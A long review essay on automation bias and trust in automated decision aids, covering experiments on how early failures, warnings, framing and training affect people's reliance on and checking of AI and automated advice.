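Experts are vulnerable too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

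| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An aid that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten random cases right in a row less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to overestimate this one. The very experienced radiologists were misled least, but even they correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms the aid got wrong.

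The experiment shows what can happen after an error-free start, but it cannot show how much of the damage that start caused. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, and a group that saw an early mistake might have followed the later mistakes nearly as often.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The main objection to relying on training comes from a review that Manzey himself co-wrote, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The AutoCAMS experiments seem to show that training can prevent it.

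Much of the conflict disappears if "prevent" means "eliminate", because no experiment has eliminated commission errors. Two of the 44 students who saw an early failure still followed the aid's next mistake, and with so few people the true rate could be as high as 15%. Manzey and colleagues suggest only that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure, and they cite the review to support using such experience in training.

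The review also says that people cannot overcome complacency with "simple practice", which is consistent with the case for letting trainees see the aid fail. Simple practice with a reliable aid consists almost entirely of successes, so if the feedback account is right, more of it would not get people to start checking the aid again.

The evidence contradicts the review's conclusion, however, if that conclusion is that training makes no difference. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people who had seen failures checked more. Instruction may also have some effect. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in AI-based hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output performed better than a control group. Crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

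The review gives attention a central role, which is a reason to expect that seeing the aid fail in training will reduce lapses in checking but not eliminate them. A failure can motivate people to put more attention into checking, but it does not increase the amount of attention they have. When the workload rises, an operator who intends to check may still open a reading and fail to take it in.

Changing the aid instead of the training does not always work either. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues expected more commission errors with the more automated versions of the aid. But six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed the fault, seven of 14 when it also listed the necessary actions, and five of 14 when it carried them out. Leaving people more of the work did not noticeably help them catch the aid's mistake, whereas one early failure probably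 did.

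## The case for a reliable first experience

A trainer may let people see an aid fail so that they check it more, but they may stop using it instead. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people should start using an aid only once it is reliable enough, because trust is hard to recover after a bad start. Many aids improve after release, so an organisation often has to choose between introducing one early and waiting for a better version.

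The argument for waiting until an aid is reliable before introducing it rests on three claims: low reliability lowers trust, early failures lower it more than late ones, and distrust persists after its cause is gone. The first claim alone would not justify waiting, because people would trust the aid less while it was poor and more once it improved, which is good calibration. A bad start does lasting harm only if people still distrust the aid after it has improved enough to deserve their trust.

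### How seen errors lower trust

People trust an automated aid less when it is less reliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment with about 190 people in which trust averaged 3.14 for a high-reliability aid and 2.30 for a low-reliability one, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether a poor demonstration also affects later use. The 577 US adults in the study first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. They predicted each result and then saw a summary of the tool's record. The tool got one, three or five of the ten diagrams wrong, depending on the group.

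Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the prompts themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what they think using the tool is worth.

| Errors in the demonstration | Average bid | Bid that matches the demonstration |
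|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows what someone would bid if they expected the tool to succeed as often as before and cared only about their average winnings. Bids fell by a statistically significant amount with each of the two increases in errors, but the total fall was 6 cents, when the demonstrations justified a fall of 20. Every group bid less than the amount in the last column, and the group that had seen the best performance was furthest below it. Some of that shortfall may come from caution about losing money, or from participants' doubts about their own prompts. Still, participants were willing to pay for a tool that had failed half the time in its demonstration. Anthis and colleagues withheld the results of the new diagrams until the end, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect of a bad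 demonstration would last.

The idea that seeing errors drives people away from automation comes largely from two earlier papers. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who had watched an aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids, unless they knew why the aid might err. One explanation is a "perfect automation" schema, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes as an expectation of flawless performance that leads people to give each error disproportionate weight. The evidence for this schema is mixed, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research has contradicted it.

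Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) went further and argued that people abandon algorithms even when the algorithms are better than the alternative. In their five studies, participants forecast outcomes such as the success of MBA students. They first watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither, and then chose whose forecasts to rely on. Those who had seen the algorithm err were much less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the person.

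This pattern is known as algorithm aversion, but people may not be reacting to algorithms in particular. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* cites work by Logg and colleagues, who found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's. These researchers suggested that the earlier studies may have measured a general preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's. The kind of mistake may also matter. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after it made mistakes that even a non-expert would confidently recognise.

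Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but the average bids (23 and 25 cents) did not differ significantly. Errors in the complex diagrams may have been just as obvious, so the two results need not conflict.

Dietvorst's studies show that seeing an aid make errors can lead people to reject it even when it is good. This is a serious concern for trainers, since any useful aid will make some mistakes. But participants made their choice after watching the forecasts, without a long period in which they could regain trust in the algorithm, so the studies don't show how long people go on rejecting a good aid.

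### An aid that improves

Rittenberg and colleagues tested whether trust recovers when an aid gets better. In their first experiment, 98 people judged online whether a pattern of small squares was mostly blue or orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49 and the pattern appeared for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its answer before each pattern appeared. The researchers told participants that the aid was not always right and that its accuracy could change, but did not say when or in which direction.

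Participants practised on 25 patterns without the aid and then judged 300 with it, in six blocks of 50. After every ten patterns, they rated their trust from 0 to 100. Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

For 53 of the participants, the aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%. For the other 45 it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust in the declining aid was high at first and then fell, as expected. But trust in the improving aid also fell steadily (p < 0.001), and it did not rise even in the last block, when the aid was always right. The two groups' trust changed in significantly different ways, but the effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.04. (Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside.)

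In the second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Its accuracy reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Participants' trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues compared this group with the one that had started at 50% and found a much larger difference in how trust changed, with a partial eta squared of 0.20.

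Several weaknesses in this comparison limit its support for waiting until an aid is good enough. The researchers recruited the 70% group later, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random. The 70% group also worked through 150 cases with a perfect aid, compared with only 50 for the 50% group. And in the first block, the 70% group trusted its aid less than the 50% group did, so a worse first impression cannot fully explain why the 50% group ended up with less trust.

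The 70% group's higher trust did not lead to better decisions either. The group's accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% in every block, including the three in which following the aid would have given a perfect score. Over the whole session, its aid was right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the other group's aid, but the group's decisions were not significantly more accurate. In the group that started at 50%, accuracy improved as the aid improved, even as trust fell, which suggests that these people still used the advice at least some of the time.

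### When distrust is correct

An aid that chooses between two answers and is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. People who distrusted it at the start were right, and their only possible mistake was to keep distrusting it later.

How long they should have distrusted it depends on how good they were without it. If a person is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then

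chance that the aid is right when they disagree = r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

This exceeds one half only when r is greater than p. The table shows what would happen to a person who is right 75% of the time when working alone.

| Aid's reliability | How often the aid and the person agree | How often the aid is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 33% |
| 70% | 60% | 44% |
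| 80% | 65% | 57% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% |

This person should overrule the aid in every disagreement until the fourth block. Low trust would thus be correct for half the session.

Without feedback, this person would also find it hard to notice that the aid had improved. Their main clue is how often the aid agrees with them, which rises by only two or three cases in 50 from one block to the next. Even a perfect aid disagrees with them a quarter of the time, and a person who is sure of what they saw will count each disagreement as the aid's mistake.

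The lack of feedback can explain why trust failed to rise, but not why it kept falling. Agreement was slowly increasing, so under Bayesian learning or the delta rule, trust that started neutral would have risen slowly. Perhaps people expected a lot of the aid before they had seen it, and their trust was still falling to the level the early blocks justified.

Several researchers hold that an aid must be about 70% reliable to be useful. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues suggest that trust tends to grow above that level and shrink below it, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people may do worse with an aid below 70–75% than with none. But no single threshold can suit every task. It is 75% for the person in the table, and would be 95% for an expert who is right 95% of the time. The threshold also depends on the number of possible answers. Hutchinson and colleagues'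 maritime task had six types of vessel, so an aid that was right 55% of the time was far better than guessing.

Low reliability had a lasting effect on participants' estimates in that task, which is better evidence that distrust persists after its cause is gone. They learned the correct answer after every vessel, so they had the information to revise their estimates, but they revised them too little.

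### Two further tests of the colour task

The same laboratory, at Dalhousie University in Canada, has since run two similar experiments. Both compared an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% with one whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and neither reproduced the fall in trust.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked participants to answer before seeing the aid's advice and then let them change their answer. They measured reliance directly, as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. They recruited 139 people but excluded 59 whose first answers were little better than guesses, which left 40 in each group. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 participants the correct answer after every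 case.

| Experiment | Feedback | Trust in the improving aid | Trust in the declining aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | No | Fell | High at first, then fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Did not change significantly | Did not change significantly, and was similar to trust in the improving aid |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Did not change significantly | Did not change significantly, but was higher than trust in the improving aid |

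In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, reliance moved in the right direction even though trust did not. The share of disagreements in which people switched rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the declining one. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. People whose aid was initially no better than a coin toss could therefore still make more use of it as it improved.

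The feedback experiment is the most direct evidence that first impressions last. In both groups, the aid was right 75% of the time overall, and people could see exactly when it was wrong. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even though by the end their aid was performing at chance and the other group's was perfect. The result needs confirmation because the statistical test seems to have treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent, since it has 452 degrees of freedom for only 80 people. That would make the difference look more certain than it is.

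### Why distrust might last

A person who has stopped paying attention to an aid cannot notice that it has improved. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where Rittenberg and colleagues worked, suggests this as one explanation for their result. Participants may have learned early that their own judgement was better than the aid's, and then checked its performance less and less.

A simple model shows how much the first few cases could matter if people behave like this. Suppose someone gives up on an aid as soon as it has been wrong more often than right, and never looks at it again. For an aid with reliability r of at least 50%, the chance that this eventually happens is

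(1 − r) ÷ r

A person using an aid that is right 90% of the time has an 11% chance of eventually giving up on it. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 10% of people for whom the aid fails on the very first case. The chance rises to 43% if the aid is right 70% of the time, and if it is right only 50% of the time, everyone eventually gives up. People who have given up don't find out if the aid later improves.

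Under the same model, a single success may be enough for a good start. If the aid always succeeds on the first case, its later failures must outnumber its later successes by two before the person gives up. This squares the original probability of giving up, reducing it from 11% to about 1% for the 90% aid and from 43% to 18% for the 70% aid.

Over-reliance can sustain itself in a similar way, but the aid's mistakes still have consequences, and users will notice some of them. Someone who ignores a good aid may never find out what it would have got right.

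In the colour experiments, the aid's answer appeared in every case whether people wanted it or not. Their accuracy or reliance followed the aid's reliability, so the experiments do not show people giving up on it completely. At work, people can often switch an aid off or stop opening its reports, so distrust could last longer there than in the laboratory.

Some people, like the disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment, may distrust an aid whatever happens in the first few cases. The detector in that experiment was right at most 70% of the time. Some of the disbelievers might have trusted a more accurate one, but the experiment didn't test this.

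### Early errors and late errors

A poor aid fails early and often, so experiments like these cannot separate the effect of the timing of failures from the effect of their number. Other researchers have kept the number of failures fixed and varied the timing of a single one.

In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), Kim, Yang and Zhang ran two experiments on how people use a predictive algorithm after it makes a substantial error. People's reliance on the algorithm fell substantially and stayed lower when the error came as they were starting to use it, but fell less and soon recovered when the error came after a long period of use.

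People have good reason to react more strongly to an early error than to a later one. A Bayesian learner with no initial expectations would lower their estimate of an aid's reliability from 0.50 to 0.33 if it failed in the first case, but only from 0.95 to 0.91 if it failed after 19 successes. This difference should be temporary, because the order of events doesn't change the learner's final estimate. Under the delta rule, an early error affects the final estimate less than a later one does. Neither account explains a lasting effect of an early error, unless people stop learning about the aid once they have stopped using it.

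Kim and colleagues found that the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. One plausible reason is that people who can use part of a prediction, or use predictions only in some cases, do not have to reject the algorithm entirely after a mistake. They can therefore keep seeing its predictions and learn that it has improved. Operators who decide case by case whether to accept an aid's diagnosis have a good deal of control, so a single early error may do less lasting harm than the main result suggests.

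Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied errors in an algorithm's legal advice. Their 208 participants judged 14 cases, each before and after receiving the advice. The researchers measured how far the advice changed participants' answers and how much participants trusted the algorithm. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, but this alone does not show that the early error did more damage.

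Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found some evidence in the opposite direction. They asked 364 people to imagine being military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classifier label 14 images. For some people it made no mistakes, and for the rest it wrongly flagged one harmless image. That image came first, last or at a random point. The researchers chose the images so that some mistakes seemed severe and others minor. Participants rated their trust once, on a five-point scale, after the last image.

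Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the classifier made a severe error on the last image. One participant whose classifier had failed on the first image wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But in the military setting, some people stayed cautious after a severe early error even though every later label was correct.

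These results are weaker evidence against a reliable start than they first appear. The average ratings for early and late errors differed by only 0.1 points, and none of the significant comparisons between individual groups was between an early error and a late one of the same severity. People who saw the late error gave their rating right after it, while those who saw the early error saw 13 correct labels before giving theirs. To find out which error has the more lasting effect, Freel and colleagues would have had to show both groups more images after the last error and ask for another rating.

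A small student project that the Berlin University Alliance published in 2025 had a similar result for trust, which was higher after an early error than after a late one. Both groups followed the AI's advice to about the same extent.

Kim and colleagues tracked reliance after each error, whereas Freel and colleagues took one trust rating at the end of a short sequence. An early error could therefore cause a larger and longer fall in use, while a late error does more to lower the final trust rating. So far, one paper on reliance supports the claim that early failures matter more, and the effect depends on how much control users have.

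### What carries over from training to use

Most of these experiments had no separate training phase with the aid. In the colour task, for example, people practised without the aid, and its poor early performance already affected their real answers. Only Dietvorst and colleagues and Anthis and colleagues first showed people how an algorithm performed and then measured whether they chose to use it. Both found that seeing more errors reduced later use, but neither followed people with an improved aid long enough to see whether the reduction lasted.

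The distinction matters because people learn different things from a bad start in real use and a failure in training. Someone who begins work with an immature aid learns, correctly, that it performs poorly, and may have no reason to expect better. A trainer who adds failures to practice can follow them with successes, and can explain afterwards how the session differed from normal use. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust largely recovered from a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, though the students had already practised with the aid when it made no errors.

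The studies also differ in how often the aid failed. Bahner and colleagues let the aid miss two faults out of ten, so trainees saw 80% reliability. In the colour task, the participants whose trust never recovered had started with an aid that was right half the time. A trainer can therefore follow the advice of Rittenberg and colleagues and still show trainees an occasional failure, because an aid that makes some mistakes in training can still be much more reliable than one that it would be sensible to ignore.

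If first impressions last, a perfect start can leave people trusting an aid too much after it gets worse, just as a bad start can leave them trusting it too little after it improves. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, the people who started with a perfect aid kept trusting it as its reliability fell to that of a coin toss, even though they saw every mistake. Their accuracy also followed the aid's reliability more closely than the other group's did, and Holland and Neyedli suggest that these participants had become less critical of its advice.

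## Whether a warning can replace experience of failure

Letting trainees see an aid fail takes up practice time and may leave some of them distrusting a good aid. If warning them about the aid's mistakes worked as well, a trainer could keep practice error-free and avoid both problems. Vicente and Matute conclude from their three experiments that a warning can reduce the influence of an AI's errors. The AutoCAMS researchers have more confidence in experience than in warnings, because some of their participants followed wrong diagnoses despite being warned.

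### Three experiments with warnings

In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants played clinicians diagnosing a made-up disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. After a short practice without help, participants classified 60 samples with a recommendation from a supposed AI above each one, and then 25 more without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, all of the same type, with the colours split 60 to 40. Its first ten recommendations were all correct, because the researchers did not want a bad first impression to interfere with the effect of the warning.

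In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read neither statement. The true error rate was about 17%. In the second, 198 people read that AI can help reduce human error, and about half of them also read that AI is not infallible and can be biased and wrong. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people, including a new group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

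The table gives the error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the last 25 samples (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
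| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer than half as many errors with the AI as those who had read no figure. The difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase. By then, the students who had read no figure were following the AI's mistakes more often than at the start, while the other two groups had stayed about the same.

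The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment but almost none in the third, although the wording was the same. Across the two experiments combined, the warning reduced errors made with the AI by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). A general warning therefore probably helps, but not much. In the third experiment, people with both the warning and the AI still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people with no AI.

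Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning kept people from learning the AI's error and repeating it on their own. In the last phase of the third experiment, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens this evidence. The second experiment supports the claim better, since unwarned participants made about twice as many errors after the AI was gone.

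The warning did not seem to make people worse at classifying the samples the AI got right. However, this task could hardly have shown such an effect, because people without the AI classified about 97% of all samples correctly. People could have ignored all of the AI's good advice and been almost as accurate.

### Framing the same figure in two ways

"20% wrong" and "80% correct" mean the same thing, but people often judge an option less favourably when they hear about its failures. Vicente and Matute recommend giving the error rate because the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group given no figure, while the "80% correct" group did not. But the difference between the two framings was far from significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point advantage for the error framing to a 5-point disadvantage.

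Earlier studies that Vicente and Matute review had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues found that the framing of a diagnostic aid's reliability affected how people used it. Kim and Song also compared a 20% error rate with 80% accuracy, but found no difference between them. Both figures lowered trust compared with giving no figure.

Stating a machine's accuracy can also raise trust, even when it should not. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants used a machine's predictions to help them judge whether texts were deceptive. They trusted the predictions more when they were told the machine's accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%, which is no better than guessing. The 50% figure lost nearly all of this effect when the researchers also explained it as a frequency. A trainer who wants to convey how often an aid fails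 may therefore do better with "wrong in one case out of five" than with a percentage alone.

These results may conflict partly because people start with different expectations. Being told that an aid is 80% reliable should lower the trust of someone who assumed it was nearly perfect and raise the trust of someone who doubted it worked at all. A trainer who doesn't know what trainees expect can't be sure whether a reliability figure will raise or lower their trust.

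Knowing how accurate an AI is may not be enough to make people rely on it appropriately. At the end of the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The students who had read no accuracy figure gave the most accurate estimates, averaging 22%, compared with 27% for the "20% wrong" group and 35% for the "80% correct" group. Yet the students who had read no figure had also followed the AI's mistakes most often. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to help people understand an AI's stated accuracy, and similarly found that better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance.

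### Understating and overstating reliability

If an honest warning has only a modest effect, a trainer might describe the aid as worse than it is. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested the effect of false descriptions. Participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told different groups that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, then followed them over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

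Participants initially expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the reliability perceived by people who had been told "90%" no longer differed from the aid's true reliability. People who had been told "60%" kept underestimating the aid until the end of each experiment.

The two false statements were equally far from the truth, so neither a Bayesian learner nor the delta rule would predict that the effect of one would last longer. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in how much the groups used the aid, which makes it less likely that the low-expectation group kept its low opinion because it had stopped looking at the aid and missed its successes. Perhaps failures are more memorable than successes. Each failure would then remind people who had heard "90%" that the figure was too high, but would confirm the low opinion of people who had heard "60%".

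When a trainer understates an aid's performance, the trainees keep a false belief about the aid but use it much as they would have anyway, which is close to the worst combination for the trainer. They may also take the next warning less seriously if they discover that the figure was wrong.

Overstating an aid's reliability looks safer only because the aid in these experiments failed so often. An aid that is 75% reliable fails about 25 times in 100 cases, while one that is 90% reliable fails about ten times. If a trainer describes a 97% reliable aid as 99% reliable, the trainee will see about three failures in 100 cases instead of one, and may need months of work to notice the difference.

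Experience can also weaken the effect of a favourable introduction. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured both how much people said they trusted a model and how often they changed their predictions to match it. According to the summary in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people reported more trust in a model with a high stated accuracy, but this advantage shrank once they saw the model perform less well.

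In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) gave younger and older adults slightly different descriptions of an automated aid. In their main study, participants then used the aid to receive packages and dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse. The descriptions changed how much people depended on the aid at first. This effect lasted through some of the aid's successes and failures but seemed to disappear as people gained more experience. A description may therefore influence trainees' first hours with an aid, when they know little else about it, without shaping their habits for long.

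### Describing an aid as advanced

Trainers also influence people when they say nothing about reliability. For *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (2025), Chu, Karcz and colleagues gave 42 students a practice job interview over video. Some days later, the students saw scores for how concise and how anxious their answers were, along with advice on how to improve. The researchers had produced the scores by hand but presented them as an AI model's.

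Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the model with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it as a deep neural network and trained it on 63 million news articles. Students had to pass a quiz on the description before they saw any scores.

Those who had read about the advanced model gave their own answers ratings closer to its scores. They were also more likely to move an earlier rating towards the model's score, agreed more with its advice, and were more willing to apply that advice in future interviews. However, their trust ratings were not significantly higher.

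Chu and colleagues ran six comparisons, and only the two based on students' own scores would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Those two also come closest to measuring reliance. The experiment can't show whether the advanced description caused over-reliance, because an interview answer has no objectively correct anxiety score. But it suggests that presenting an aid as the latest technology may weaken a warning given in the same training session.

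### An instruction to stay sceptical

A trainer can also tell people how to behave. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments at Paderborn University with 131 people in total. Depending on the experiment, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did the task alone, then again at least a day later with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time over the next three, and 90% again in the last three.

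All participants in the experiments heard a mild warning that the AI was very good but might make some errors. One group also heard a stronger warning that these errors could be obvious to people and that human intuition was a useful guide to them. The researchers told this group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two categories apart and rises as they improve. The AI's advice improved the sceptical group's d′ by an average of 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. The difference is tiny, and the two estimates overlap. The stronger warning was supposed to help, but it did so in only one of the four experiments.

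The small loss did not come from the blocks in which the advice was poor. There the sceptical group scored 1.4 and the other group 1.3. It came from cases in which the AI was right, because the sceptical group gained less from correct advice. Even these differences hardly show in how often people agreed with the AI:

| Group | Agreed with wrong advice | Agreed with correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Told to stay sceptical | 44.2% | 85.1% |
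| Not told to stay sceptical | 46.0% | 85.9% |

A warning helped in the Spanish experiments but not in the German ones, although the two AIs were about equally reliable (83% and 80% overall). The participants differed in how well they did the tasks without advice. In the Spanish experiments, people working alone classified about 97% of the tissue samples correctly. In Paderborn, the average d′ without advice was 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct for someone with no leaning towards either answer. Scepticism therefore did no harm in the Spanish task, where people did better without the AI. In the German task, most people needed the advice, and rejecting it at random would have made them less accurate.

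A warning that makes people more cautious about everything is useful only if they can tell which advice to reject or didn't need the advice. It can also do harm when the aid deserves trust. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias.

The timing of the warning may matter too. A trainer's warning usually comes once, before the work begins. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, which tell users to check the output. They cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before the conversation did not change users' attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another, by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance.

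### Adding experience to a warning

None of these experiments compares a warning with failures in training. The AutoCAMS experiments come closest, because everyone in them heard a warning and only some people also saw wrong diagnoses. Those people checked more, so experiencing failures had an effect beyond that of the warning. It remains unknown whether failures would work equally well without a warning.

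*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on detecting phishing emails. Some participants read how reliable an automated detector was, and some learned from feedback during the task. Feedback brought their trust closer to the detector's true reliability, both in what they did and in what they said. The description only increased the trust they reported. This supports experience over description, although the feedback came during the task rather than in earlier training, and it covered the detector's successes as well as its failures.

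The effects of a warning and of an early failure are hard to compare because the tasks were very different. The general warning in the experiments by Vicente and Matute reduced errors by roughly a quarter. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, adding one early failure to a warning was associated with a reduction of about three-quarters, but both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be similar.

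Experience does not always change behaviour either. Participants in Paderborn noticed when the advice got worse, since their trust fell and stayed lower after it improved. But their performance with the advice was the same after the bad period as before it, and dozens of errors had not made them better at rejecting later ones. They may have been unable to tell good advice from bad, in which case neither a warning nor a failure could have helped them much.

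Even when people can check the aid's advice, a general warning may still fail because it contains little information. "The aid can be wrong" is true both of an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases and of one that fails once in five, so trainees can believe the warning and still conclude that checking isn't worth the effort. Seeing a failure gives them some idea of how often the aid is wrong and lets them experience the consequences of not checking.

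A warning can also reduce how much a later failure lowers trust. In *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), malfunctions and takeover requests during people's first drive in an automated vehicle temporarily lowered their trust, but not if they had learned about the system's limitations beforehand. A trainer who plans to show a failure might therefore warn trainees first to protect their trust. If people check more only because their trust has fallen, the warning could make the failure less effective at teaching them to check. But in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, checking stayed high even after trust had recovered.

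Error-free practice may also cancel out much of a warning's effect. Suppose a trainee is told that an aid is right 80% of the time and gives this statement as much weight as seeing the aid succeed eight times and fail twice. If the aid then gets ten practice cases right, a Bayesian learner's estimate of its reliability rises to 18/20, or 90%. After ten more successes the estimate reaches 93%, so the expected failure rate has fallen from 20% to about 7%. If the aid instead fails in two of the first ten practice cases, the estimate stays at 80%.

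## How far and how long the effect of a training failure reaches

There is a good case that seeing an aid fail in training protects people from only one kind of mistake, and perhaps only once. In a Berlin experiment, trainees who had seen an aid miss faults became better at catching missed faults but no better at catching wrong diagnoses, and the other trainees caught up with them after one missed fault in the test. In a later experiment, differences in trust that came from training disappeared during a three-hour test.

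### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

The main evidence that the effect is narrow comes from Bahner and colleagues. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. All the students heard the warning, and half also saw the aid miss two of ten faults in practice. The 100-minute test came straight after training and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, gave a wrong diagnosis for the last, and handled the rest correctly.

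| | Warned only | Warned and saw two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to catch the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Eight of the ten students who had already seen the aid miss faults caught the first missed fault, compared with two of the 11 in the other group. Chance would produce a gap that size less than 1% of the time. The students who had seen missed faults also looked at about a third more readings while the aid was silent. But this does not clearly explain their success, because students who caught the first missed fault had not looked at significantly more readings than those who failed to catch it.

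None of this helped the students recognize the wrong diagnosis at the end, which misled 74% of them, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. The groups also had not differed significantly in how thoroughly they checked the aid's first nine diagnoses.

The same laboratory's earlier experiment with wrong diagnoses had the opposite result. Those trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly but, according to Bahner and colleagues, did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence alone. But it is consistent with the other experiment, since in both, each kind of failure improved only the behaviour that could have caught it. Researchers who study simple alarms similarly distinguish how people respond to a warning from what they do while the alarm is silent, although they still dispute whether the two are independent.

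Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators can tell an aid's functions apart, which they consider desirable. A trainee who saw the aid miss two faults out of ten also saw it diagnose the other eight correctly. Starting from a uniform prior, this trainee should expect the aid to detect 75% of faults and to diagnose about 90% of those correctly. A trainee whose aid made no mistakes should expect 92% for both. The first trainee therefore has much more reason than the second to watch for missed faults, but only slightly more reason to check a diagnosis.

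The narrow effect may therefore mean that the students learned accurately from what they saw. Apart from the general warning, nothing in their training suggested that the diagnoses were unreliable. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each of an aid's functions and the ways it can fail.

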